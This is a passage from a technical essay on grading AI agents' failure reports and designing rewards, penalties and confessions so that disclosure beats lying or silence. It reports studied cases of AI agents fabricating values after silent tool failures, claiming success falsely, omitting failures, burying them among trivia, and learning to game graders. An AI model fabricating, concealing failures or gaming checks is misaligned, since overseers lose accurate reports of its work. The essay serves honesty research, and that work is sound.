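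A second model then reads the log and marks each item as satisfied, not satisfied or undecidable. It ignores the agent's claims and accepts only tool outputs and file contents as evidence. In one failed run, an agent had to package a small program and serve it from a package index. The second model marked four of the six items as satisfied. The other two made up the failure list, because the agent hadn't built the package file or started the server.

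Writing these checklists is inexpensive. *CM2* (2026), which uses similar ones as a training reward for agents, puts the cost at about $0.10 per trajectory. The instructions to the model should also exclude trivial items. The prompt in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) requests an exhaustive list of yes-or-no questions, but excludes any that aren't essential to a completely correct response.

The checks miss some failures. When Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence for a satisfied item with a plausible wrong value, the judge changed its verdict to "not satisfied" in 73.5% of cases and to "undecidable" in another 4.6%, but still accepted the item in the rest. On SWE-bench, the judge couldn't decide 42.1% of the items from the log. Counting all undecidable items as failures would put work that may be fine on the list. It would be better to list them as "not verified", which a report can cover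 by saying that the agent didn't check them.

*When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how often agents skip such checks. The researchers selected 215 research questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. A language model split each question into its conditions, then went through the agent's trajectory step by step, recording whether the search results supported, refuted or didn't settle each condition and whether the agent affirmed, denied or ignored it. The paper calls an answer "underverified" if the search results didn't support every condition, even if the answer was correct.

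Between 52.1% and 94.9% of runs ended with an underverified answer, depending on the agent. Ko and colleagues call the underlying error illusory completion, because the agent treats the question as resolved while some conditions are still open or violated. They identify four patterns:

- The agent asserts that a condition holds without evidence.
- It overlooks evidence that a condition fails.
- It repeats fruitless searches and then stops.
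- It never addresses a condition at all.

In a human check, 93% of the automatic verdicts on underverified answers were correct. Recording what the agent believed helps with a failure list because it shows whether the agent forgot a condition or wrongly thought it had settled it.

Ko and colleagues also tried showing the agent an updated list of conditions during its search. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this reduced underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. With Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained for long searches, underverified answers fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%. A requirement list can therefore help an agent do the work as well as help a grader judge the report, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent checks everything.

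Requirement lists leave out whatever the user took for granted. Users rarely write "don't delete unrelated files", and such expectations are harder to add if every item must quote the request. Qin and colleagues also warn that an agent trained on a checklist could learn to satisfy its wording, for instance by fabricating tool outputs in the log.

### Faults planted in advance

A developer who breaks something on purpose knows at least one failure that an honest report should mention. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) did this with 1,024 requests for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank account balance. The model had to call a tool, which returned something unusable no matter how often the model retried.

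Two of the eight kinds of failure, a server error and a timeout, came with an error status. The other six came with the status "ok", but the value was garbled, redacted, out of date, empty, cut off or missing from the expected field.

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 688 requests that the tool was designed to answer. In 96 of them (13.95%), the model's answer included a value that the tool's output couldn't support. In one more, the answer left out the value but gave a false reason for doing so. The table combines these two errors.

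| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

All 97 dishonest responses followed a failure that the tool had marked as a success. A program that collected only error statuses would have missed all of these failures and listed only ones that the model reported honestly.

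The 45.3% may overstate the harm because it counts answers that repeat the unusable output as fabrications, and an answer like "Your balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead almost no one. The evidence is also limited to models from 2025. Sethi and colleagues tested three others (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) under fewer conditions. Telling these three to rely on the tool's value raised their fabrication rates by 6 to 17 percentage points over a neutral prompt.

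Other testbeds plant more realistic faults or isolate the report more completely. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduces nine kinds of fault into a real file system, a database, a local web server and a restricted shell. Its 30 tasks have alternative routes to the answer, so an agent can recover from a fault instead of only reporting it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) sets the failure and the missing evidence in advance and tests only whether the final report accurately describes what the model did and didn't observe.

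Even when a fault is planted, a grader can misjudge an honest report. In the other 336 requests that Sethi and colleagues wrote, the user wanted something the tool had never offered. A model that said so was correct, but a judge without the tool's description could label the statement a false excuse. In a human check, the annotator rejected all ten of the judge's verdicts of this kind.

A developer should therefore validate each planted fault before using it. Smyth and colleagues did this for the defects, or "needles", that they hid in files for agents to review. Their needle registry describes each defect and records every file and line needed to identify it. They applied three checks outside the full task:

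1. A model that receives only the relevant files must report the defect. Otherwise, agents might miss it because the evidence is too obscure.
2. When the defect is repaired and everything else stays the same, the model must not report it. This rules out defects that a model would guess from the topic alone.
3. If the evidence is spread over several files, the model must not report the defect when any of those files is missing. Otherwise, the registry would demand more reading than the defect requires.

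The third check quickly becomes a lot of work, since a defect spread over three files has six smaller combinations to test. In the full reviews, agents that hadn't read all of a defect's registered evidence reported it only 1.8% of the time, which suggests that the registry lists the right lines.

These needles are defects in the material, not failures in the agent's work, but the same checks would work for a planted failure. For example, a developer could write a migration script that always exits with an error. Given the request and the relevant log entries, a grader should list the failure. It should list nothing if the developer replaces the error with a success or removes one of the entries needed to recognise the failure.

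Most of the effort in planting faults goes into building and validating the tasks, and scoring is easy after that. But the list covers only the faults the developer thought of. An agent may cause other failures in the same run, so a report that mentions every planted fault can still be incomplete.

### Asking the agent

The agent can also list its own failures. This takes almost no extra work, and the list may include gaps that are hard to find in a long log. Sethi and colleagues tested a minimal version. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction listed the cases that count as a failure, including empty results and redacted values.

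With a required status line, the share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without that line, reduced it only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. When the model wrote "FAILED", the answer that followed was honest over 99.6% of the time. A missing line is also a useful warning, because the model fabricated a value in nearly half of those cases.

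Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so "FAILED" was always correct. The results don't show how often the model would write it after a successful call. The model also had to judge only one tool result, while an agent at the end of a long task would have to recall dozens of steps.

In the running example, the developer could require the agent to mark the bug fix, the migration and the tests as done, failed or not attempted. The grader could then compare these answers with the report. If the agent marked the migration as failed but left it out of the report, the grader would see the omission.

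The agent can't list a failure that it didn't notice or that a subagent concealed from it. If each entry can lower its score, training also gives it an incentive to leave entries out. One attempt to remove that incentive is a "confession", a second account scored only for honesty. Without such protection, the agent's answers are better for adding entries to a failure list than for showing that the list is complete.

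### Which failures are reportable?

Agents run into many errors that the reader doesn't need to know about. Suppose in the running example, the first test run crashes with an import error because a package is missing. The agent installs the package and reruns the tests, and 37 pass and 3 fail. It also tries to open a settings file that doesn't exist, then moves on.

The table shows how three possible rules apply to these events. A failure could be reportable if it is unresolved at the end, if it changes what the reader would do, or if it contradicts a natural reading of the report. The report here is Report A, which claims that all tests pass and doesn't mention the migration.

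| Event | Unresolved at the end | Changes what the reader would do | Contradicts a natural reading of Report A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The migration exits with an error | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| 3 of 40 tests fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Import error; the agent adds the package to the project's dependencies | No | No | No |
| Import error; the agent installs the package only on its own machine | No | Yes | Probably |
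| The agent can't open a settings file that never existed | Yes | No | No |

A program can apply the first rule with little computation, and the rule correctly drops the import error when the repair is complete. But it also drops the error when the repair works only on the agent's machine, so the reader will hit the same crash. It would also drop a test that failed twice and then passed without any change to the code, although a reader would want to know that the test is unreliable. The rule keeps the attempt to open a missing file, even though that failure was harmless.

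Asking which failures would change the reader's actions gives the right answer in all five rows. But someone has to judge what the reader will do, and the clinical graders in an earlier example agreed little on severity until they had a written rubric. A rubric for coding agents could list the usual consequences, such as having to rerun a step, install something, delay a release or check a result by hand.

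The rule about contradictions depends on how the report is worded, so it can't produce a list of failures that is independent of the report. An agent in training could also avoid having to mention the migration by writing a narrower report, such as "here is what I changed in the date parser".

One workable rule is to list a failure if it, or the agent's repair of it, leaves something at the end of the run that would change what a reasonable user does next. A program can gather candidates from unresolved errors, unmet requirements and changes the agent made during repairs. A model with a rubric then removes the harmless ones. The grader should look for contradictions between the report and the run only afterwards, when it checks the report's accuracy. For example, an import error removed from the list as harmless still matters if the report says the tests ran without trouble at the first attempt,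 because the error makes that claim false.

### Would an agent learn to report only the listed kinds?

If a developer rewards an agent for admitting failures only when they leave an error message, the agent can learn to earn the full reward by repeating every unresolved error in its report, without comparing its work with the request or considering which files it left unread. An agent that disclosed all kinds of failures would earn the same reward, so training would not favor it. Planted faults create the same problem if they all look alike.

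Two results fit this concern. Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about every failure with an error status but dishonest about 19% of those without one, so honesty about one kind of failure doesn't imply honesty about another. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly concludes that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. Neither result comes from a training experiment, and failures without an error status are also harder to notice.

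Ko and colleagues compared Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained with extensive reinforcement learning, with a prompted agent based on gpt-oss-20b. Tongyi DeepResearch left a condition unaddressed in fewer runs (33% versus 55%) but asserted a condition without evidence in more runs (20% versus 7%). Training may have replaced one kind of failure with another, although the underlying models also differ.

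Smyth and colleagues point to an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which safety training removed misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones. This is evidence that good behaviour can fail to transfer between settings, although the experiment wasn't specifically about reports. GPT-5's training on broken tools is more relevant, but without a comparison model that skipped this training, later models' failure to mention unread files can't show whether its effects transferred.

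The evidence on this question therefore seems indirect so far. A direct test would reward one agent for admitting failed commands and failing tests, and train an otherwise identical agent without that reward. It would then compare how often each agent discloses failures that produce no error message, such as forgotten requests, unread files and tools that return unusable data with the status "ok". If the first agent disclosed more of these failures than the second, the training would have taught it something broader than repeating error messages.

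Until someone runs such a test, a developer can draw the failure list from a mix of sources and keep at least one kind of failure out of training as a check. Sethi and colleagues suggest that tools should convert unusable results into explicit errors, which would probably make deployed agents more honest. In training, some tasks should still leave those results unmarked so that the agent practices noticing failures itself.

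## What should silence about a failure cost?

If a developer penalises only false success claims, an agent whose migration failed can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the migration. The report's reader then knows no more than if the agent had lied.

Counting silence as well as false claims can reverse a comparison of models. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59.0%. On false claims alone, Grok ranks first of the twelve models and Opus eighth. Including reports that don't mention the gap raises Grok's figure to 75.6% but leaves Opus's at 59.0%, because Opus never stayed silent. Opus then ranks first and Grok fifth, while GPT-5.6 Terra falls from second to tenth.

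A developer could also count a silent report as a fraction w of a false claim. Grok then scores 9.8% + w × 65.9%, which equals Opus's score when w is about 0.75. A developer who considers silence half as bad as a false claim would therefore rank Grok ahead, and one who considers them equally bad would choose Opus.

These figures compare finished models. They don't show that training against false claims made Grok silent, because the models differ in many other ways, and each of these two ran in its own developer's software.

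### Does a penalty on lies produce silence?

A direct test would be to penalise an agent's false success claims but not its omissions of failures, and to count both before and after training. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest experiments are on question answering and puzzles.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models to write long answers. An answer scored 1 only if a checker found every claim supported, with a deduction of up to 0.2 for thin answers. On questions about a supplied document, one model's share of correct claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but its number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The average number of correct claims per answer therefore fell from about twelve to six. Wang and colleagues describe this as an evasive strategy, in which the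 model avoids errors by saying too little.

They tried two ways of making the answers fuller. Rewarding a higher number of claims lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests. Rewarding answers for being more informative than the original model's barely changed the number of claims. Shorter answers don't always lose this much, though. In the earlier experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a similar all-or-nothing reward removed mostly false claims and left the number of correct ones almost unchanged.

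A penalty can change a report's wording as well as its length. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can produce evasive language and partial truths that the detector rates as more honest.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) counted false claims of success and silence separately. Its models had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They first learned from examples to admit failed attempts, and then trained with a reward for correct solutions only, so what they wrote about a failure did not affect the reward. Across 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, 27% of failed answers claimed success and 21% ended without comment. With an added penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers, these shares fell to 14% and 2%.

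Here both lying and silence became rarer, so silence didn't replace lying. But the added penalty preserved the model's existing habit of admitting failure, and a penalty aimed at false claims could work quite differently.

The same experiments show how hard a direct test would be. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model 20 times, changing only the random seed. The model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures. If a developer trained one agent with a penalty on lies and one without, a difference in how often they omitted failures could easily be chance, so the test needs several runs of each.

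### Three ways to score an omission

The first way applies importance-weighted recall to the failure list. If the failed migration weighs 3 and the three failing tests together weigh 2, Report A scores 0, and it would score 0.6 if it admitted the failed migration. A run with an empty failure list needs its own rule, such as giving the report full marks.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward of this kind for factual answers. Its recall reward treats contradicted and missing facts alike, but a second reward, for precision, penalises only contradictions. A false statement therefore lowers the total reward more than saying nothing does.

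Recall is the share of failures that a report discloses, so each omission lowers it less when there are more failures. If all failures count equally, hiding one of two halves the score, and hiding one of ten lowers it by a tenth. A developer can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount for each undisclosed failure.

The second way treats silence as a statement. The grader adds one claim to every report, "there are no other failures you need to know about", and scores it like any other outcome claim. This fits the way people read reports, but the added claim has to be about failures, not the work in general. Reports normally leave out routine successes, since naming every action would make a report as long as the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 coding sessions and found that a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. The median session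 had 59 actions, and its report made four claims.

The amount a report omits is also a weak sign of the work's quality. After adjusting for session and report length, the share of unmentioned actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

A single implied claim has the same weakness as the gate, because once it is false, hiding a second failure adds no penalty. The grader can instead treat the report as making one implied claim for each thing the user requested. In the running example, silence about the migration would count as claiming that the migration succeeded.

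The third way is to require a failures field. An agent that writes "none" there after a failed migration has made a false statement that the grader can quote. The grader still has to find the failure, but no longer has to decide whether a vague sentence elsewhere counts as disclosure. Requiring one entry per request also narrows the search, because the grader can check "migration: done" against the database.

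*Failure-Transparent Agents* tested a form with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) on six models, giving each 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses under an ordinary prompt, 9.3% when the prompt also told them to be open about limitations, and 0.8% with the form. Useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models didn't simply refuse.

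The form changed the wording, rules and layout of the response together, so the test couldn't separate their effects. No task had a working tool, so the test also couldn't show whether the form makes agents doubt successful work. The gain may also depend on the prompts. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false success claims under the ordinary prompt reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and was close to zero when the prompt applied no pressure. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports mixed results for the same kind of form on other models.

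A form might help partly because it gives a model a place to begin admitting failure. Feng and colleagues stopped their small models at the end of a failed attempt and let them continue. The models admitted failure in 76% of continuations, and in 83% when the researchers inserted only the paragraph break that usually preceded an admission in the training examples. Also adding a message that the answer was wrong made no clear further difference. The effect depended on the format the models had learned, so models might need training on a particular form field before it works as well.

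Training an agent to fill in a failures field may also not teach it to report failures elsewhere. Wang and colleagues included an explicit instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of a model's training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on those questions dropped to zero. The agent might likewise go back to omitting failures when a user asks for a free-form summary. Some training tasks should therefore ask for a report without the field.

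All three methods also need a rule for runs that end without a report. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database, and 123 of them produced no report. If a missing report carried no penalty, an agent could avoid the penalty for omitting a failure by not reporting at all. But in 122 of those 123 trials the agent had run out of turns, so a developer should reserve a turn for the report before penalising its absence.

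### How large does the penalty need to be?

Let k be what the agent loses by disclosing a failure, for example because the grader gives less credit for work the report describes as broken. Let M be the penalty the grader subtracts for an omission from what the report would otherwise earn. As before, d and f are the grader's detection rate and false alarm rate, here for omissions.

A silent agent loses dM on average. An agent that discloses loses k for certain, and a further fM on average because of false alarms. Disclosing is better when k + fM < dM, which gives

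M > k ÷ (d − f)

Fox and colleagues measured d and f on clinical notes. With their single prompt (d = 0.369, f = 0.062), M would have to exceed k/0.307, or about 3.3k. Nobody has measured these rates for agents' reports, so the table only illustrates how the formula behaves and shouldn't be used to set a penalty.

| Grader | d | f | Penalty needed | Average loss for a complete report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
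| Score from 0 to 10, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56k | 3.6k |
| Yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | 9.8k | 3.1k |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 4.6k | 0.12k |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 3.3k | 0.20k |
| Single prompt on commercial notes, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 2.4k | 1.1k |
| Single prompt on commercial notes, adjusted threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 3.7k | 0.19k |

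If d and f are equal, as they nearly are in the first row, the agent is equally likely to be penalized whether or not it discloses, so no value of M makes disclosure worthwhile. If f is larger than d, a bigger penalty makes silence more attractive.

The last column is fM, the average amount that a complete report loses to false alarms when M is at its minimum. It matters as much as the penalty. The single prompt with its original threshold needs the smallest penalty in the table, but a complete report then loses more to false alarms than it loses by disclosing the failure. The pipeline needs nearly twice that penalty, but a complete report loses only about a ninth as much to false alarms. The size of the penalty depends on the difference between d and f, and the loss to honest agents depends on their ratio, so a developer should look at both before choosing a threshold.

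Reducing k is usually safer than raising M. If an admitted failure earns 0.2 and an unnoticed one earns 1, k is 0.8 and the penalty must exceed 2.6. If credit for the work depends on hidden tests, or the developer keeps that credit the same regardless of the report, k is close to zero.

The formula assumes one hidden failure. If there are two and each report can be penalized only once, an agent that admits one failure loses k and still risks the penalty for omitting the other. It may then prefer to admit neither, which is another reason to penalize each omission separately.

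The formula also assumes that the agent knows about the failure and that training can compare silence with disclosure. If all eight sampled reports hide the migration, their scores differ only by which ones the grader happened to flag, and training reinforces the wording of those it missed. In coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions directly could increase them while the model still produced some, but couldn't restore them once they had disappeared from its samples. A developer may therefore need to train the agent on examples of candid reports before the penalty can have any effect.

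### Should silence cost as much as a lie?

The case for equal penalties is that omitting a failure can mislead the reader as much as lying about it. Someone who receives a report on the date fix with no mention of the migration will probably assume that the migration ran, just as if the report had said so. If silence carries any smaller penalty, training will also favour omitting failures over lying about them. With a penalty of 5 for a lie about the migration and 1 for silence, the developer will see fewer false claims, but readers will be as badly informed as before.

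A careful developer who notices that a report doesn't mention the tests can run them, but one who reads "all tests pass" has a reason not to. On this ground alone, a lie seems somewhat worse than an omission, though the difference is much smaller when the reader can't tell that something is missing.

A stronger argument for a smaller penalty is that omissions are harder to establish. A grader can point to a false claim in the report, but for an omission the grader has to show both that the report doesn't disclose the failure and that it should have. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* shows how the first step can go wrong. Its scorer flagged 49 of 616 written reports for missing or denying the damage, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. One report had named the table the agent had dropped, then said that another table was untouched. Whether a failure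 should have been disclosed is also open to dispute, since the models that Fox and colleagues used barely agreed on the seriousness of omissions without a written rubric.

Some proposed standards of truthfulness cover only what a system states, so they do not address omissions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of deception by language models, describes a standard of "narrow truthfulness" that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021. It requires AI systems to avoid negligently making statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. An agent would not violate this standard by leaving the migration out of its report. Such a standard is easier to enforce, but it does not protect readers from accurate reports that leave out failures.

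Becker's point about offences that are hard to detect supports a larger penalty for omissions. The detector that Yang and colleagues tested flagged 87% of false claims and 2.2% of true ones, so the formula requires a penalty of about 1.2k for a false claim, compared with 3.3k for an omission. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the rates for false claims and omissions come from different tasks, and the former are per claim while the latter are per note. The objection to a larger penalty is that the heaviest penalty would then apply where the grader's verdicts are least reliable.

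These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. The agent is influenced by the average penalty, after allowing for the chance of detection. If a lie and an omission both carry a penalty of 5k, then at the rates above the average penalty is about 4.3k for a lie, 1.8k for silence, and 1.3k for an admission (k itself, plus 0.3k for false alarms). Admission is still the agent's best choice and lying its worst, as they should be, even though lies and omissions carry the same penalty when detected. The developer only has to make that shared penalty large enough to deter omissions, which are harder to detect.

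If two graders using a rubric disagree about whether the reader needed to know of a failure, the developer can leave it off the list of failures that agents are penalized for omitting and keep the full penalty for the others. A reduced penalty for every disputed omission would do little to deter the serious ones and would still punish many harmless ones.

Using the same penalty for false success claims and omissions has a drawback, because a large penalty for false claims also encourages an honest agent that is unsure of its work to underclaim. If this happens, the developer can lower the penalty for false claims without changing the one for omissions. In the example, lying would still bring a higher average penalty than silence until the penalty for false claims fell to about 2.1k.

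### When can a reader assume the worst?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and decides whether to reveal it. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that staying silent can reveal the low quality a seller hoped to hide. Suppose a product comes in four equally common grades, and sellers can prove the grade at no cost. If buyers treat an unlabelled product as average, sellers of the two best grades gain by labelling theirs. Buyers then realise that an unlabelled product must be of the third or fourth grade, so sellers of the third grade label theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with only the worst products unlabelled, so buyers are right to assume the worst about any product without a label.

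Unravelling depends on the seller being able to prove any true claim, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out. It fails when the buyer doesn't know how much evidence the seller has and the seller can't prove that there is no more. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this result to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). Sellers with nothing to disclose have to stay silent, so when a seller with bad news also stays silent, the buyer can't tell them apart. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, analyses a sender who runs a series of private experiments and can prove each result, but can't prove that these were all the results.

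None of these papers is about AI agents, so applying them here extends their argument beyond their findings. An agent resembles Lou's sender in that it can show the log of a failed migration but can't use any log to prove that nothing else went wrong. Suppose 20% of runs have reportable failures and agents hide all of those failures. Then 80% of the reports that mention no failure still come from runs without one, so a reader who assumed the worst would usually be wrong.

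Readers have more reason to be suspicious when failures are common and admissions are rare. In OverclaimBench, 988 reports mentioned no gap in coverage, but only 366 of them (37%) came from runs that had touched every file. A reader of those reports should have assumed the review was incomplete unless the agent provided evidence otherwise.

An agent can often supply that evidence for the things a user requested. It can attach the output of the final test run, or query the database to show its new structure. Since a successful agent could easily prove its success, the reader can treat a requested item without evidence as not done, and silence about it no longer helps the agent. The reader can't apply this rule to failures outside the request, such as an accidental deletion, because an honest agent has no way to prove that none occurred, so a grader has to look for them.

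Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed that unravelling can also fail when disclosure is costly, and k is such a cost. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses another exception, in which the receiver has only a few possible actions, such as buying or not buying. An agent likewise has no reason to prove that its code is better than average if the developer will merge it either way.

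During training, a grader with a list of the agent's failures can check whether the agent had anything to disclose, which a reader can't do, and penalise silence only when there was a failure to report. The agent learns from those penalties rather than from its eventual readers' suspicions, so an accurate list can make disclosure the better strategy even if those readers are trusting.

### Serious failures buried among trivial ones

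An agent that loses points for every omission can avoid the penalty by reporting everything. Suppose Report C lists the failed migration and the failing tests among eighteen harmless entries, such as the settings file that never existed and an import error the agent fixed. The report has perfect recall, but a reader may well stop before reaching the migration.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *Eat Your Precision*, where they trained a model to answer medical questions and rewarded it for the weighted share of required items that each answer covered. They then tested a second reward, FORK, which combines this recall with precision, defined as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. A separate model judged whether each answer was better than the untrained model's.

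| Reward | Required items covered | Necessary and correct sentences | Average length | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Recall, with two general items added to the list | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK (recall and precision) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general items required everything in an answer to be necessary and correct. Adding them to a long list of other items hardly helped. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage while making the answers far shorter and more precise.

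To judge whether a sentence is necessary, Ryu and colleagues give each required item one credit and divide it among the sentences that address the item. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit is high enough. Repeating a point therefore leaves less credit for each sentence that makes it, and a sentence that addresses no required item gets none.

For an agent's report, the corresponding precision would be the share of reported failures that were worth reporting. The harmonic mean that Ryu and colleagues use to combine the two is

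score = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

where a β above 1 gives recall more weight. Report C has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/20, or 0.1. Suppose Report D mentions only the failing tests and hides the migration. With equal weights for the two failures, its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1. At β = 1, Report D scores 0.67 and Report C scores 0.18, so the agent does better by hiding the migration than by burying it. The two scores are equal at β = 3. A developer who thinks a hidden migration is worse than eighteen needless entries has to set β higher than that, or give the migration a larger weight.

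A plain average of precision and recall carries a similar risk. When Ryu and colleagues tried one, the model's coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2% because gains in precision made up for the loss. In a failure report, the same average would let an agent make up for omitting a failure by being precise in the rest of the report.

Precision also depends on the grader's judgement of what the reader needs. The grader that Ryu and colleagues selected agreed less closely with stronger models about necessity (a correlation of 0.53) than about factual correctness (0.70). And if the failure list is incomplete, an agent would lose points for reporting a real failure missing from it. The grader should therefore count an entry against the report only after establishing that the failure was harmless.

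Research on factual answers suggests that a reward must strongly discourage filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward that includes a relevance term, but the term contributed so little that the reward still rose with the number of true, irrelevant claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that a relevance reward prevented this at first. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons and contained 23% more detail. When the researchers increased the reward for detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, and its win rate fell to 45.7%. A developer who rewards an agent for each admitted failure should expect similar filler, and the agent could also create trivial failures on purpose so that it can admit them.

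Scoring the order of the entries addresses burying more directly. If readers usually look at three entries, the grader can give credit for a serious failure only when it appears among the first three. Report C would then get no credit for the migration it lists 15th. The grader has to rank failures by severity for this to work, and it is easier to agree on a ranking that only separates critical failures from the rest.

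A length limit forces the agent to choose what matters, without requiring the grader to judge every entry. But a limit of three entries also forces the agent to omit failures when a run has seven serious ones. The developer can apply the limit to the opening summary, allow a full list below it, and require the summary to state the total, as in "seven failures, the three most serious first". The grader can check that number against the failure list, and a reader who sees only the summary still knows there is more to read.

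## Does a separate honesty score help when graders can be fooled?

The penalties considered so far are meant to outweigh the reward an agent loses by admitting a failure. A developer can also try to remove that loss by giving the agent a place to admit failures where doing so can't affect its reward for the task. This matters most for work that no hidden test covers.

### Three ways to combine the scores

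Suppose an agent is asked to review a folder, reads only half of the files, and writes a brief. A task grader sees only the brief. It gives 10 points if the review seems complete and 4 if the brief admits that half of the files are unread. A report grader compares the brief with the record of opened files, and gives 1 point if the brief seems accurate and −1 if it finds a false claim. It catches a false claim with probability d, and we assume for now that it never flags an accurate brief.

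If the developer adds the two scores, a false claim of full coverage earns an average of 10 + (1 − d) − d, or 11 − 2d, points, where d is the chance that the report grader catches it. Admitting incomplete coverage earns 5. Even if the grader catches every false claim, lying earns 9 points, because the task reward outweighs the penalty. If the developer multiplies the report score by a weight w, lying earns less than admitting only when w is above 3 ÷ d, and the developer has to recalculate that weight whenever the task reward changes.

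A gate withholds the task reward from any run whose report the grader finds false. Alternatively, the agent can write a second account after the brief. A grader scores this account only for honesty, and it doesn't affect the task reward.

| Arrangement | Lying earns | Admitting earns | Admitting pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 11 − 2d | 5 | never |
| Sum, report score weighted by 10 | 20 − 20d | 14 | d is above 30% |
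| Gate on the task reward | 10(1 − d) | 4 | d is above 60% |
| Separate account, honesty score only | 1 − 2d | 1 | d is above 0 |

The gate also gives the whole attempt a zero if the agent did the work well but described it wrongly, so training discourages the good work along with the false sentence. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the same task credit whatever the agent writes. That would remove the six-point gap in this example, but the task grader would need a way to find out how much the agent had read without relying on the brief.

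The separate account looks best in the table because it works even with a weak grader. If the grader also flags honest accounts at a rate f, honesty still earns more whenever d is above f. Any penalty is then large enough, because the agent loses no points by disclosing a failure in the separate account. However, the table's last row covers only that account. In the brief itself, claiming full coverage still earns 10 points, while admitting the gap earns 4.

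### How OpenAI trained confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a confession about that answer. The confession contains:

- a list of the instructions and objectives, explicit or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
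- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score affects only the training of the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives extra reward for admitting it.

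The reward model scores a confession on how well its evidence supports the model's account, without an answer key showing whether the model complied. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can therefore add confessions to any training task, without building special tasks to test honesty. For agents' reports, this might avoid the need for a failure list, but only if the reward model can detect an incomplete confession without one.

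OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were meant to provoke cheating, hallucinations, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is the probability of both things happening, so the share of failures left unconfessed depends on how often the model failed to comply. That share would be 11% if the model failed to comply in 40% of responses, and 44% if it did so in only 10%.

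OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

### The experiment with a weak judge

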